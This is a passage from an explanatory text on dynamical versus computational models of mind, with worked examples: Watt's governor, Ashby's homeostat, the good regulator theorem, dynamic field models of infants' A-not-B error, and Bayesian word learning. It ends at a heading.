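The left side is the angular acceleration. On the right, ω is the engine's speed in radians per second, n is the number of spindle turns for each turn of the engine, g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arm and r measures friction at the hinge. The first term is the outward push from the rotation, the second is the pull of gravity, and the third is friction, without which the arms would keep swinging indefinitely.

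The arms can rest only where their velocity and acceleration are both zero, which requires

sin θ × ((nω)² cos θ − g/l) = 0.

One solution is θ = 0, with the arms hanging straight down. The other is cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). A cosine cannot exceed 1, so this solution exists only if nω is at least the square root of g/l. With arms half a metre long and n = 1, g/l is 19.62 and the critical speed is 4.43 radians per second, or about 42 turns a minute.

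| Engine speed (radians per second) | Stable angle of the arms |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0° |
| 4.5 | 14° |
| 5 | 38° |
| 6 | 57° |
| 8 | 72° |

We can check which resting angles are stable by pushing the arms slightly off the vertical. For small angles the first two terms add up to about (ω² − 19.62)θ. At a speed of 4 this is −3.62θ, which pushes the arms back down. At a speed of 5 it is +5.38θ, which pushes them further out. The arms then settle at 38 degrees, because they accelerate outwards at 30 degrees and inwards at 45 degrees.

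The change at 4.43 is a bifurcation of the same kind as in dx/dt = ax − x³. Below this critical speed, the only attractor is the vertical position. Above it, the vertical position is unstable and there are two attractors, one on each side of the spindle. Watt's device has an arm on each side. The angle changes steeply just above the critical speed, where a speed increase of less than 2 per cent lifts the arms by 14 degrees.

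The engine's speed also changes, because the arms control the throttle. A second equation, which van Gelder gave only in outline, makes the change in engine speed depend on the throttle setting. The two equations describe a feedback loop that holds the speed nearly constant. For example, if a heavy load needs the throttle opening set by arms at 38 degrees, and a light load needs the smaller opening set by arms at 45 degrees, the engine settles at 5.0 radians per second under the heavy load and 5.3 under the light one.

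### Van Gelder's computational governor

Van Gelder compared Watt's governor with an imaginary one designed by a programmer, which measures the flywheel's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If the speeds differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates how much the pressure should change and then how far to move the throttle valve, moves the valve, and starts again. Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, lists the parts such a machine would need, from a speed meter to an executive that keeps the operations in order. These parts pass each other symbols that stand for speeds and pressures.

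In Watt's governor, the arm angle and the engine's speed change at the same time, each affecting the other, rather than in a sequence of steps. Wheeler, who supports van Gelder, calls this *coupling*. The engine's speed is a state variable of the engine and a parameter of the governor. The arm angle is a state variable of the governor and sets the throttle opening, which is a parameter of the engine.

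The imaginary machine may be more elaborate than it needs to be, but Wheeler argues that a simpler version that ignored steam pressure would still measure, calculate and act in separate steps, using symbols for what it measured. Calling Watt's device an analogue computer because it turns speeds into valve openings does not answer van Gelder's argument. He accepted that it does this, but by "computation" he meant the manipulation of representations.

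His conclusion therefore depends on whether the arm angle represents the engine's speed, in the sense of standing for it and being of use for that reason. He gave four reasons to think that it does not:

- Standard explanations of the governor never mention representations.
- A correlation between angle and speed would not be enough to make one represent the other.
- The correlation fails whenever the speed is changing, because the arms lag behind.
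- Angle and speed determine each other at every moment, a relationship "much more subtle and complex" than the concept of representation can handle.

### Does the arm angle represent the engine's speed?

In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, Bechtel argues that the angle of the governor's arms represents the flywheel's speed. He agrees that correlation is not enough for representation and also requires a user, another part that relies on the representation to do its job. In the governor, the user is the valve. The flywheel's speed cannot open or close the valve directly, so Watt added the spindle and arms to convert the speed into an angle that could.

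This answers van Gelder's other objections fairly easily. An explanation can describe one thing standing for another without using the word "representation". An indicator that lags behind its object misrepresents it for a while, but representations are sometimes inaccurate. A representation and its object can also influence each other, as when a driver brakes after looking at the speedometer and so changes the speed it shows.

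The philosopher Anthony Chemero asked what the word "representation" adds once we have the equations. One answer is that it helps us explain faults. Suppose the belt driving the spindle slips, so that the spindle makes only 0.9 turns for each turn of the engine. The arms now rise to 38 degrees when the engine runs at 5.6 radians per second, and the valve opens only as far as it should at 5 radians per second. The equations predict this if we change n to 0.9. But a mechanic who knows that the arms are supposed to indicate speed can also say that they now indicate it wrongly, which explains why the engine runs too fast and helps identify the part to repair.

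Despite Bechtel's argument, Watt's governor still differs from the computational one, because it has no separate steps of measuring, calculating and acting. Van Gelder also claimed that any division of its smooth operation into parts would be arbitrary. *Static-Dynamic Hybridity in Dynamical Models of Cognition*, in *Philosophy of Science*, points out that his own equations divide it. The engine's speed is a variable in the equation for the engine but a fixed parameter in the equation for the arms, which is how we calculated the arms' resting angle of 38 degrees. In this *quasistatic approximation*, modellers work out where a system would settle if its input were fixed, then let the input change and follow how the system responds.

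The linkage between the arms and the throttle has no equation of motion because the modeller assumes it is rigid enough to act instantly. Such choices depend on what the modeller wants to explain, so a machine or mind described by smooth equations may still have separable parts or stages.

### The dynamical hypothesis

Van Gelder suggested that cognitive systems may be more like the governor than like a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of computation. In *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, Eliasmith (1997) argues that the governor is a poor counterpart to the Turing machine. Because Turing defined his machines mathematically, researchers can prove that other systems are equivalent to them. The governor is a physical device, and nothing about it determines which other systems are relevantly similar. Eliasmith concludes that it can serve only as an example.

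He also objects that van Gelder uses "computation" too narrowly. Researchers who model the mind with neural networks describe the networks as computing, although the networks' states may change continuously. Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend, whose model of motivated choice van Gelder offered as a dynamical success, also described their model as carrying out computations. Van Gelder even allowed that attractors and trajectories could serve as representations in a dynamical model of thought. Eliasmith asks why the governor would not be representational on such a broad view, and van Gelder's four reasons do not give a good answer.

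In 1998 van Gelder stated his position more carefully as the *dynamical hypothesis*, which has two parts. The *nature hypothesis* is that cognitive agents are dynamical systems. The *knowledge hypothesis* is that we can understand them as dynamical systems, using the tools of dynamical systems theory. Either could be true without the other. A brain might be a dynamical system too complicated to understand in this way, and a modeller might find a differential equation useful for approximating a digital computer's behaviour.

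The nature hypothesis needs a definition of "dynamical system", since even a laptop contains voltages that change continuously. Van Gelder defined a dynamical system as a quantitative one, in which changes of state depend on the distances between states and, typically, on how much time has passed. A digital computer has discrete states that we can interpret systematically, and it moves between them in discrete steps according to an algorithm. One object can be a system of both kinds, so the hypothesis has to concern the particular variables that produce thought. This definition answers Eliasmith's complaint that the governor does not pick out a class of systems, because membership in the class no longer depends on resemblance to the governor.

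One of van Gelder's examples comes from experiments by Scott Kelso in which people wag both index fingers. At low speeds they can comfortably move them in phase or half a cycle apart. As they speed up, the second pattern becomes unstable, and above a critical speed only the first remains. The Haken–Kelso–Bunz model describes the phase difference φ between the fingers by

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ.

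The in-phase pattern, φ = 0, is stable for all positive a and b. The pattern at φ = 180 degrees is stable only if b/a is greater than 1/4, a ratio assumed to fall as the fingers speed up. Two attractors therefore become one as the fingers speed up, the reverse of what happens to the governor's arms as the engine speeds up. The experiment supports the knowledge hypothesis for coordinated movement, but much less so for reasoning or planning, and van Gelder left the general question to further research.

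### Ashby's homeostat

Watt's governor works only because he connected it the right way round. If the valve opened as the arms rose, a small increase in speed would let in more steam and the engine would keep speeding up. Ashby, the psychiatrist who wrote *Design for a Brain*, made the same point about an automatic pilot. If it were connected in reverse to the ailerons, it would make every roll worse until the plane crashed. In the late 1940s he built a machine, the *homeostat*, that could correct such a mistake on its own.

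The homeostat had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sent out a current proportional to how far its magnet had swung from the centre. This current pushed the magnets of all four units, including its own. Each of the 16 connections had a setting for the direction of its push and another for its strength. Depending on the settings, the magnets either returned to the centre after being disturbed or swung away from it.

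Ashby could set the connections by hand or let stepping switches set some of them, with one switch for each unit. Each switch had 25 positions, with settings he took from a published table of random numbers. Whenever a magnet swung more than about 45 degrees from the centre, its unit's switch moved to a new position, then moved again every two or three seconds until the magnet came back. The four switches had 25⁴, or 390,625, possible combinations of positions.

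A simplified pair of units shows how this restores stability. Let x₁ and x₂ be the positions of two magnets, each with a tendency to return to the centre:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + qx₂ and dx₂/dt = px₁ − x₂.

The solutions grow or shrink like e^(λt), where λ = −1 ± √(pq). Every disturbance dies away if pq is less than 1, but if pq is greater than 1, one value of λ is positive and the magnets swing outwards. Suppose p is −2 and q is 2, so pq is −4 and the pair is stable. If an experimenter reverses the sign of p, pq becomes 4 and the magnets swing outwards. The switch then changes q repeatedly until the pair is stable again, for example at q = −2.

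Ashby recorded this behaviour in the real machine. When he reversed the effect of the first unit on the second, the switch settled on a position that reversed the effect of the second on the first. In his recorded tests with one or two units, the switches took one to four moves to settle.

Engine speed is a fixed parameter in one part of the governor's equations and a variable in another. The homeostat's switches have a similar double role. During a trial, their settings are parameters that determine where the magnets go. Over a longer period, the settings are variables, and the magnets determine when they change. Ashby noted that someone who watched only the magnets would think the machine changed its behaviour spontaneously, while someone who also watched the switches would see that everything was determined. Cybernetics therefore used discrete jumps as well as smooth change, as a thermostat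 with two thresholds does.

### Adaptation without a plan, and its price

The homeostat kept changing its settings until its magnets stayed within limits, with no description of its surroundings and no calculation of which setting would help. It could therefore cope with changes that Ashby had not thought of when he built it. He once tied two of the magnets together with a glass fibre. The machine became unstable, then found new settings that were stable with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, it became unstable again. Reiter's axioms, by contrast, allow only for the actions that their author listed.

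Ashby thought that animals adapt in the same way. He described an experiment in which a rat received electric shocks through the floor of a box and could stop them by pressing a pedal. At first it ran, jumped and bit the bars until it happened to hit the pedal, but after about ten trials it usually went straight to it. He also argued that living things must work like this, because an animal that changes from one regular way of behaving to another must contain something that changed and then stayed the same. That is a good argument for a lasting inner change, but it does not show that random trials caused the change.

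Ashby listed the homeostat's shortcomings. Each setting either worked or failed, so it could not improve gradually, as a puppy does when it becomes steadier on its legs. Adapting to one environment usually destroyed its adaptation to an earlier one. It also could not avoid a danger that gave no warning, because it changed its settings only after a magnet had moved too far.

The most serious problem was the time a random search takes. If a random setting has an independent one-in-ten chance of meeting each requirement, and meeting one requirement takes a second on average, then meeting three together takes 100 seconds and meeting ten together takes a billion seconds, or about 32 years. A machine that could meet the ten requirements one at a time and keep each success would need about ten seconds. Adding units causes the same kind of difficulty, because all the magnets must be stable together,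 and in a fully connected machine a new setting in one unit can upset the rest. Ashby therefore concluded that a large adaptive system needs parts that can adjust somewhat independently of each other.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

Ashby later took a different view of what a controller needs, arguing with Conant in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970) that a regulator must model a system to regulate it successfully. They believed their theorem made modelling necessary rather than optional and gave brain science a theoretical foundation.

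The theorem concerns a set S of events in the system, a set R of actions by the regulator and a set Z of outcomes. Each pair of an event and an action produces one outcome. The probabilities of the events are fixed, and a regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each event. Conant and Ashby measure success by the *entropy* of the outcomes,

H(Z) = −(the sum over all outcomes z of p(z) log₂ p(z)),

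which is zero when the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become more varied. An optimal regulator is one with the lowest possible entropy.

For example, suppose that an engine's load is equally likely to be light or heavy, and that the throttle can be narrow or wide.

| | Narrow throttle | Wide throttle |
|---|---|---|
| Light load | steady | too fast |
| Heavy load | too slow | steady |

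Suppose an engine's load is equally likely to be light or heavy. A regulator that sets the throttle by tossing a coin keeps the engine steady half the time and makes it run too fast or too slow a quarter of the time each, so the entropy of the outcome is 1.5 bits. Always keeping the throttle narrow gives an entropy of 1 bit. Setting it narrow for light loads and wide for heavy ones gives 0, the lowest possible value.

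The theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator chooses its action as a function of the system's event. The proof first shows that an optimal regulator always produces the same outcome in response to the same event. If it sometimes produced one outcome and sometimes another, shifting some probability to whichever was already more common overall would lower the entropy, so the regulator would not be optimal. Then, if several actions lead to the same outcome for an event, the regulator can drop all but one of them without loss. This leaves a function from events to actions, like the pairing of loads with throttle positions.

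This is a much weaker claim than the one in the title. Conant and Ashby noted that other regulators can do equally well without being models, but called them unnecessarily complex. For example, if two throttle positions both kept the engine steady under a light load, a regulator that chose between them at random would be optimal, though its choice would not be a function of the load.

The theorem also uses a very weak notion of a model. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that the system could be very complex while the regulator is an identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Even a constant function counts, so if one throttle position suited every load, a valve stuck in that position would be a model of the engine. Low entropy does not guarantee a good result either, since an engine that always overheats has an outcome entropy of zero. The proof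 also leaves out how the regulator gets information about what the system is doing.

Conant and Ashby distinguished regulators that respond to an error from those that respond to its cause. A cow's brain raises heat production when the blood cools, but the cow's skin also detects a cold wind before the blood has cooled. A regulator that responds only to errors cannot remove all variation, because some error has to occur first. Watt's governor responds only to errors, so its engine runs a little faster under a light load.

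### Models that an observer attributes

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a result that covers every good regulator, including agents that only partly observe their surroundings. They use a different notion of a model, in which an observer assigns beliefs to the agent's inner states.

In their setting, time passes in steps. At each step the agent acts according to its state, the environment changes, and the agent updates its state in response to a sensor reading. The observer picks a *good set*, the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty collection of combinations that the system never leaves once inside.

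The thermostat with thresholds of 18 and 20 illustrates the construction. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off, and success means staying between the two thresholds. Starting at 18 with the heater on, the system cycles forever through on at 18, on at 19, off at 20 and off at 19. The observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 18 or 19, and "off" as the belief that it is at 19 or 20.

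These beliefs change as a reasoner's should. If the heater is on and the room is at 18 or 19, the room will next be at 19 or 20. A reading of 20 rules out 19, and the thermostat switches to its "off" state, in which its belief includes 20. Virgo and colleagues require the new belief to include every possibility that the reading leaves open, but it may include others, so an agent may forget. These beliefs resemble the belief states in a POMDP but are simpler, because they are sets of possibilities without probabilities.

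Their theorem states that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can assign it beliefs that are consistent in this way and always imply that its goal is met. The proof shows that a set of combinations the system never leaves is the same mathematical object as a consistent assignment of beliefs, written in a different notation. The agent can therefore be described correctly both as a dynamical system and in terms of beliefs.

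The theorem is so general that the model may be trivial. A doorstop has a model according to the theorem because it keeps doors open, but it has only one state and its "belief" never changes. At the other extreme, a detective's beliefs change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues suggest that what matters is how closely an agent's states are intertwined with its environment, and they leave measuring this to future work. Their theorem also covers only deterministic systems in discrete time, and they stress that the beliefs depend on which goal the observer chooses and where the observer draws the agent's boundary.

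The result gives some support to Bechtel, because in a step-by-step version of the governor each arm angle would correspond to a range of engine speeds, even while the arms lag. It does not show that the governor contains a model in any stronger sense, since the doorstop meets the same condition. It also does not support Conant and Ashby's advice that the designer of a regulator should begin by building a model, and Ashby's homeostat had already succeeded without one. In the simplified pair of units, though, an observer who finds the magnets stable with q at −2 can infer that p is greater than −0.5, so the setting that random trials reached carries information about the environment it suits.

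## Infant reaching and word learning: dynamic fields against other accounts

Van Gelder's finger-wagging example concerns coordinated movement, where differential equations are an obvious choice. Psychologists have also applied dynamical models to behaviour that others explain by what people know or infer. Two cases are how infants reach for things and how children and adults work out what a new word means.

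### The A-not-B error

An experimenter hides a toy under one of two lids, A, while a baby watches. After a few seconds the baby is allowed to reach, and usually finds the toy. After several repetitions, the experimenter hides the toy under the other lid, B, in full view. A baby of 8 to 10 months typically reaches for A again, but by about 12 months most babies reach for B.

The psychologist Jean Piaget, who discovered this *A-not-B error*, thought it showed an immature concept of an object. Spencer, Smith and Thelen (2001), in *Tests of a Dynamic Systems Account of the A-not-B Error*, summarise his view that infants at this stage can search for hidden things but still tie an object to their past actions with it. A modeller could express the missing knowledge as a persistence rule like those in the Yale shooting story. A toy under lid B stays there unless something moves it, so an infant who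 knew this rule and saw the toy go under B should reach to B.

The rule has no term for the time since hiding, yet infants' performance depends heavily on it. In 1989 Diamond and Doar found that 8-month-olds did better with no delay than after 3 seconds, 10-month-olds did better after 3 seconds than after 8, and 12-month-olds did better after 8 than after 12. *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* points out that Piaget's account does not explain why a few seconds should weaken an infant's knowledge of objects. Diamond proposed instead that infants have to remember B during the delay and suppress the habit of reaching to A. Psychologists now widely use the task to measure these two abilities, according to the review *Executive functioning in the first 24 months*.

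Infants also make the error when nothing is hidden, which is a further difficulty for Piaget's account. In 1999 Smith, Thelen, Titzer and McLin ran the task without a toy. The experimenter waved one of two lids, put it back, and after a delay pushed the box within reach. In a common version of this task, with six A trials, two B trials and a 3-second delay, about 80 per cent of infants aged 8 to 10 months *perseverate*, meaning that they keep reaching to A after the experimenter has waved B. Both lids stay in view throughout, so the error does not require a belief about hidden objects. A defender of Piaget could reply that the error has a different cause when a toy is hidden, but the two versions look so alike that this claim needs separate evidence.

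### The field equation

In *The dynamics of embodiment*, Thelen, Schöner and colleagues (2001) proposed a mechanism that could produce the error in both versions. They gave their model no object concept. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* explains that they wanted to see how much of the behaviour they could reproduce without one.

Their approach, *dynamic field theory*, describes a plan to reach as a curve. For every direction x in which the infant might reach, the curve gives a level of activation u, which stands for the activity of the nerve cells that favour that direction. The state of the system is therefore a whole function rather than a few numbers. Schöner, in *Dynamic Field Theory*, writes the rule for its change as

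τ ∂u(x, t)/∂t = −u(x, t) + h + S(x, t) + ∫ w(x − x′) σ(u(x′, t)) dx′.

The left side is the rate of change at direction x, multiplied by a time constant τ. A large τ makes the field slow. The terms on the right are:

- **Decay, −u.** With nothing else on the right, activation would shrink towards zero, losing about 63 per cent of its value in each period of length τ.
- **Resting level, h.** This is a negative number, and a field without input settles there.
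- **Input, S.** Anything that draws the infant towards a direction raises the activation there.
- **Interaction, the integral.** The function σ is close to 0 where activation is negative and close to 1 where it is clearly positive, so only sites above the threshold of about zero affect the others. The weight w is positive between nearby directions and negative between distant ones. An active site therefore excites its neighbours and suppresses everything further away.

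Interaction between sites makes decisions possible. Once activation at one site passes the threshold, neighbouring sites excite each other until a peak forms, and the peak inhibits all competing sites. The peak is an attractor of the field and represents a decision to reach in that direction. It forms through a bifurcation, when a strong enough input makes the flat, low-activation state unstable.

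### How old reaches beat a fading cue

Several inputs act on the field. The two visible lids each provide a weak, constant input. Waving a lid provides a strong input that stops when the waving stops, and previous reaches leave a weak but lasting memory trace. Pushing the box within reach raises activation across the whole field.

*Cue salience and infant perseverative reaching* (Clearfield, Dineva and colleagues, 2009) gives values for a later version of the model. The resting level is −12, each lid adds 2, a standard cue adds 10, several reaches to one side leave a trace of about 1 there, and pushing the box forward adds 9. A simplified calculation for the first B trial ignores random noise, ignores interaction until the field reaches the threshold, and assumes that the cue lasts long enough to have its full effect.

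| Moment in the trial | Activation at A | Activation at B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cue | −9 | −10 |
| Cue at B has just ended | −9 | 0 |
| One τ later | −9 | −6.3 |
| Three τ later | −9 | −9.5 |
| After the push forward | 0 | −1 |

When the cue ends, B's activation is far above A's. It then falls back towards −10, following −10 + 10e^(−t/τ), and drops below A's when 10e^(−t/τ) reaches 1, after about 2.3τ. The trace at A is only a tenth as strong as the cue, but it lasts through the delay. If the push comes later than 2.3τ, it lifts A to the threshold while B is still short of it. A peak forms at A and suppresses B, and the infant reaches the wrong way.

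In this simplified calculation, raising the cue from 10 to 17 delays the moment when A overtakes B only from 2.3τ to 2.8τ, because activation decays exponentially. When interaction is included, the stronger cue helps more. It lifts B to 7, well above the threshold, so the sites around B excite one another and their activation fades much more slowly.

Clearfield and colleagues ran the full model, with noise, 300 times for each combination of cue strength and delay. Without a delay, perseveration fell gradually as the cue got stronger. With a 3-second delay, perseveration stayed high over a wide range of cue strengths and dropped fairly suddenly for the strongest.

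### The test with brown, striped and flashing lids

They then tested 108 nine-month-olds, 18 in each of six groups. Every lid looked the same from above, plain brown on a brown box. The undersides, which an infant saw only when the experimenter waved the lid, were plain brown, painted with coloured stripes and dots, or fitted with three flashing lights. The experimenter pushed the box forward either at once or after 3 seconds. Each infant had six A trials and then two B trials.

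| Underside | Delay | Reached to A on both B trials | On one | On neither | Share of B trials with a reach to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | none | 10 | 8 | 0 | 78% |
| Brown | 3 seconds | 10 | 5 | 3 | 69% |
| Stripes and dots | none | 5 | 4 | 9 | 39% |
| Stripes and dots | 3 seconds | 13 | 3 | 2 | 81% |
| Flashing lights | none | 6 | 2 | 10 | 39% |
| Flashing lights | 3 seconds | 5 | 2 | 11 | 33% |

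The delay made a clear difference only for the striped lids. With brown lids, infants perseverated even when they could reach immediately, and with flashing lights, most reached correctly even after 3 seconds. Earlier studies had generally found no perseveration without a delay, and researchers had concluded that the error comes from having to remember B. In the field model, the error comes from too little activation at B when the infant reaches, which either a dull cue or a long delay can cause.

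Two other theories of the error are compatible with these results. One attributes it to limited mental capacity, and the other to competition between habit and conscious representation. Clearfield and colleagues argue that neither would have predicted this particular interaction between cue and delay. The results support the model's ordering of conditions better than the exact shape of its curves. Three kinds of lid are too few to distinguish a gradual decline from a sudden one, and the researchers did not know where each lid fell on the model's scale of cue strength.

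### Older children, repeated mistakes and a repair to the model

Nothing in the equation is specific to infancy, so older children should make similar errors when a task gives them few visible landmarks. Spencer, Smith and Thelen tested this with 92 two-year-olds in five experiments. Children watched an adult bury a toy several times at one place (A) in a long sandbox, and then at a second place (B) 8 to 10 inches away. When they searched 10 seconds later, they looked too close to A. This bias was smaller when children had fewer A trials, and it shrank over repeated B trials. Other researchers had found that young children's searches in a sandbox drift towards its centre, but this drift would not depend on how often the toy had been at A.

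In the model, growing older corresponds to a higher resting level, so a weaker input can create a lasting peak. The same kind of model has also been useful beyond reaching. *Connecting the Dots* describes how researchers applied one to the A-not-B task, to recalling locations and to telling positions apart, which separate theories had previously explained.

The 2001 model had a serious flaw, which Dineva and Schöner (2018), in *How infants' reaches reveal principles of sensorimotor decision making*, call a conceptual mistake. At the end of the delay, the modellers picked the direction with the highest activation, so the field itself made no decision. The memory trace also recorded the cue rather than the reach. When Schöner's group controlled a robot in this way, its movements were erratic, because random fluctuations kept changing which target had the highest activation. In the repaired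 version, which the calculation above follows, the push forward makes a stable peak form, and that peak leaves the memory trace. Sometimes no peak forms, which corresponds to an infant who does not reach.

An infant sometimes reaches to B by mistake while the experimenter is still cueing A. In the earlier model, this mistake had no influence on later reaches. In the repaired model, it leaves a trace at B, which should make another such mistake more likely and later perseveration at A less likely. Dineva and Schöner pooled data from several experiments and found both effects, although this pattern alone could also arise if some infants prefer one side.

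Munakata, Sahni and Yerys (2001), in *An embodied theory in search of a body*, questioned whether the original model was as embodied as intended. The objection has some merit, since the equation contains reaching directions but no arm. But it does not affect the explanation of the error, which depends on competition between a fading cue and a lasting trace.

### Three Dalmatians

A learner hears someone call a Dalmatian a "fep". The word could mean Dalmatian, dog or animal, among many other things. After one example, people tend to guess dog, a category of middling breadth that psychologists call the *basic level*. After seeing two more feps, both Dalmatians, they tend to decide that the word means Dalmatian. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, explain this narrowing as a response to a *suspicious coincidence*, because if "fep" meant dog, it would be odd for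 all three examples to be Dalmatians.

Elimination by logic cannot explain the change, because the second and third Dalmatians rule out none of the meanings that the first one left open. Simple association does not explain it either, because the word has correlated perfectly with both the features of a dog and those of a Dalmatian.

Xu and Tenenbaum give each possible meaning h a prior probability and update it by Bayes' rule, which requires P(X | h), the probability of seeing the examples X if h is the meaning. They assume that the examples are a random sample of the things the word applies to. If h covers size(h) objects, each has a probability of 1/size(h) of being the next example. For n examples that all fit h,

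P(X | h) = (1/size(h))ⁿ.

If any example does not fit h, the probability is 0. Xu and Tenenbaum call this formula the *size principle*.

Suppose there are 100 dogs, 10 of them Dalmatians, and the learner considers only the meanings "dog" and "Dalmatian". A single Dalmatian has a probability of 1/10 under the narrow meaning and 1/100 under the broad one, so it favours the narrow meaning by 10 to 1. Three Dalmatians have probabilities of 1/1,000 and 1/1,000,000, so they favour the narrow meaning by 1,000 to 1. Suppose also that the learner initially considers "dog" 50 times as probable as "Dalmatian", which reflects the preference for the basic level.

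| Dalmatians seen | Evidence for "Dalmatian" over "dog" | Posterior odds, "dog" to "Dalmatian" | Probability that a poodle is a fep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 100 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1,000 to 1 | 1 to 20 | 0.05 |

The prior of 50 to 1 is a choice, so critics can object that Bayesian modellers can pick priors to fit any result. But each further Dalmatian multiplies the odds in favour of the narrow meaning by 10, whatever the learner believed at the start.

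The result depends more on the assumption about sampling. If a speaker instead points at whatever is nearby and says truthfully whether it is a fep, naming a Dalmatian favours neither meaning, because it is a fep under both, and three Dalmatians are no more informative than one. The model therefore predicts that learners narrow the meaning only when they think someone chose the examples to illustrate the word. Earlier experiments by Xu and Tenenbaum, and others by the psychologists Molly Lewis and Michael Frank, found this pattern.

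### Together or one after another

Xu and Tenenbaum found the predicted narrowing in adults and in children. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, was 2.0 in their experiment with adults and 1.01 in the one with children. A d of 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

Their participants saw the three examples side by side. In 2011 John Spencer and Linda Smith, who had both worked on the sandbox study, joined Perone and Samuelson in asking whether this mattered. They suspected that people who see three Dalmatians together can compare them, notice and remember their shared spots, and so generalise more narrowly without making any judgement about sampling. If so, the effect should disappear when people see the examples separately, as children usually do in everyday life.

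They showed the pictures one at a time, for a second each time. They had found the usual effect when they showed all the pictures together, but now it reversed, and people were more willing to extend the word to other dogs after three examples than after one. The two experiments gave effects of −0.61 and −0.30, although both estimates were uncertain enough to be compatible with no effect. Members of the group later built a dynamic field model of word learning that reproduces both the original finding and the reversal.

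Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, noticed other differences between the two studies. Xu and Tenenbaum had shown adults the single-example trials before the three-example trials. Spencer's team had shown the three-example trials first in its main experiments with one picture at a time. The teams also differed in whether they grouped similar trials together and whether they reused a word for the same kind of object.

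Lewis and Frank ran 12 online experiments, each with 50 adults, covering various combinations of these choices. They registered the designs of ten in advance. Participants saw one or three examples of a new word such as "wug", for example one or three green peppers, and then picked out all the other wugs from 24 pictures. Lewis and Frank measured how often participants included other kinds of pepper.

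| | Single-example trials first | Three-example trials first |
|---|---|---|
| Examples shown together | 1.10 to 1.27 | −0.04 to 0.02 |
| Examples shown one at a time | 1.24 to 1.43 | −0.43 to −0.18 |

Each cell gives the range of Cohen's d over three experiments. Lewis and Frank reproduced the original effect and the reversal, but trial order explains most of the difference between the two results. When single-example trials came first, the effect was as large with pictures shown one at a time as with pictures shown together. Reusing the word and grouping the trials made no reliable difference.

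The suspicious coincidence effect therefore still appears after the change in timing, at least for adults and for gaps of a second or so. These experiments do not show whether it also appears in young children who hear a word on different days. The dynamic field model's match to both earlier results is also weaker evidence than it seemed, because the experiments behind those results differ in trial order as well as timing. The theory behind the 2011 experiments did not predict that order would matter.

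### What each model leaves out

Lewis and Frank suggest that someone who has just seen three green peppers treats a single green pepper in a later trial as the fourth example. The later trial then gives strong rather than weak evidence for the narrow meaning. Xu and Tenenbaum's equations do not allow for this, because they treat each word separately.

Xu and Tenenbaum's equations do not represent the order or timing of examples, even within a single trial. Multiplying three factors of 1/10 gives 1/1,000 whether the examples appear together, a second apart or a week apart. Independence from order suited MYCIN's certainty factors, but here it means that the model cannot predict an effect of how examples are presented unless the modeller adds something. Xu and Tenenbaum wanted to explain what makes people's generalisations sensible, not to describe the psychological process.

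The dynamic field equation for reaching predicts how a delay of a few seconds will affect an infant's reach, but dynamic field models do not explain why a person *should* narrow the meaning of a word after three similar examples. A modeller could choose interaction weights that broadened a word's meaning after three Dalmatians, and the equation would work just as well. The size principle explains why narrowing helps. If the examples are a random sample, a learner who follows Bayes' rule will guess the right meaning more often in the long run.

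In *Word learning as category formation* (2025), a learner compares objects that appear together, and features that recur across them are more likely to become part of the stored meaning. For examples shown together, this process model makes the same prediction as Bayesian inference without calculating any probabilities. Comparing features is one way a learner might arrive at the narrow meaning, which the size principle justifies.

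### Would a Bayesian model with limited memory close the gap?

Such a model would close much of the gap for infants' reaching. In it, an infant uses past trials and a fading memory of the cue to work out which lid, A or B, the experimenter has just waved. If the infant starts with a flat prior over how often the experimenter chooses A, then after six A trials out of six the probability that the next is also A is 7/8, or odds of 7 to 1. Suppose that a fresh memory of the cue is 50 times as likely when the experimenter waved B as when the experimenter waved A, and that this ratio falls to 3 after 3 seconds. The probability of B is then 50/57, or 0.88, with no delay and 3/10 after 3 seconds. A dull cue with a starting ratio of only 5 gives 5/12, or 0.42, even with no delay.

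This reproduces the main results. It also gives a reason for the error that the field equation lacks, which is that relying on past experience is sensible when a memory is unreliable. But Bayes' rule alone does not produce the fall from 50 to 3. The modeller has to add a rule for how memory changes over time, and that rule is itself a small dynamical system.

The Bayesian infant also has no reason to repeat its own mistakes, because reaching to B while the experimenter is cueing A is no evidence about which lid the experimenter will wave next. Dineva and Schöner's pooled data suggest that real infants' mistakes affect their later reaches, as the field model predicts. To match this, the Bayesian model would need a further assumption, such as that the infant confuses what it did with what it saw.

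For word learning, limited memory is probably the wrong thing to add to the Bayesian model. Forgetting could make three examples count as one, and could even reverse the effect if people forgot the details of the breed. But when single-example trials came first, showing the pictures one at a time did not weaken the effect. People's answers changed when an earlier trial had shown three examples, so they seem to have remembered too much. A Bayesian model that carried evidence over between trials would predict this, because a fourth Dalmatian raises the evidence from 1,000 to 1 to 10,000 to 1.

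That extension still leaves two puzzles. People generally assume that different words have different meanings, so giving the single pepper a new name should have kept it separate from the earlier three, but it made no difference. The fourth example should also produce a slight reversal however the pictures are presented, but Lewis and Frank found one only when they showed the pictures one at a time. They speculate that this format left people less certain and so more inclined to fall back on the basic level.

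## One system, two descriptions: a two-way choice and an evolved agent

The Bayesian and dynamic field models of infants' reaching make different predictions about what an infant does after a mistake, so experiments can help to decide between them. Some other pairs of models do not compete. For a quick choice between two options, a statistical test and a differential equation are almost the same model. In 2015, Randall Beer and Paul Williams analysed a small simulated agent with two kinds of mathematics and got two different accounts, both correct.

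### Tossing a coin until the evidence is strong enough

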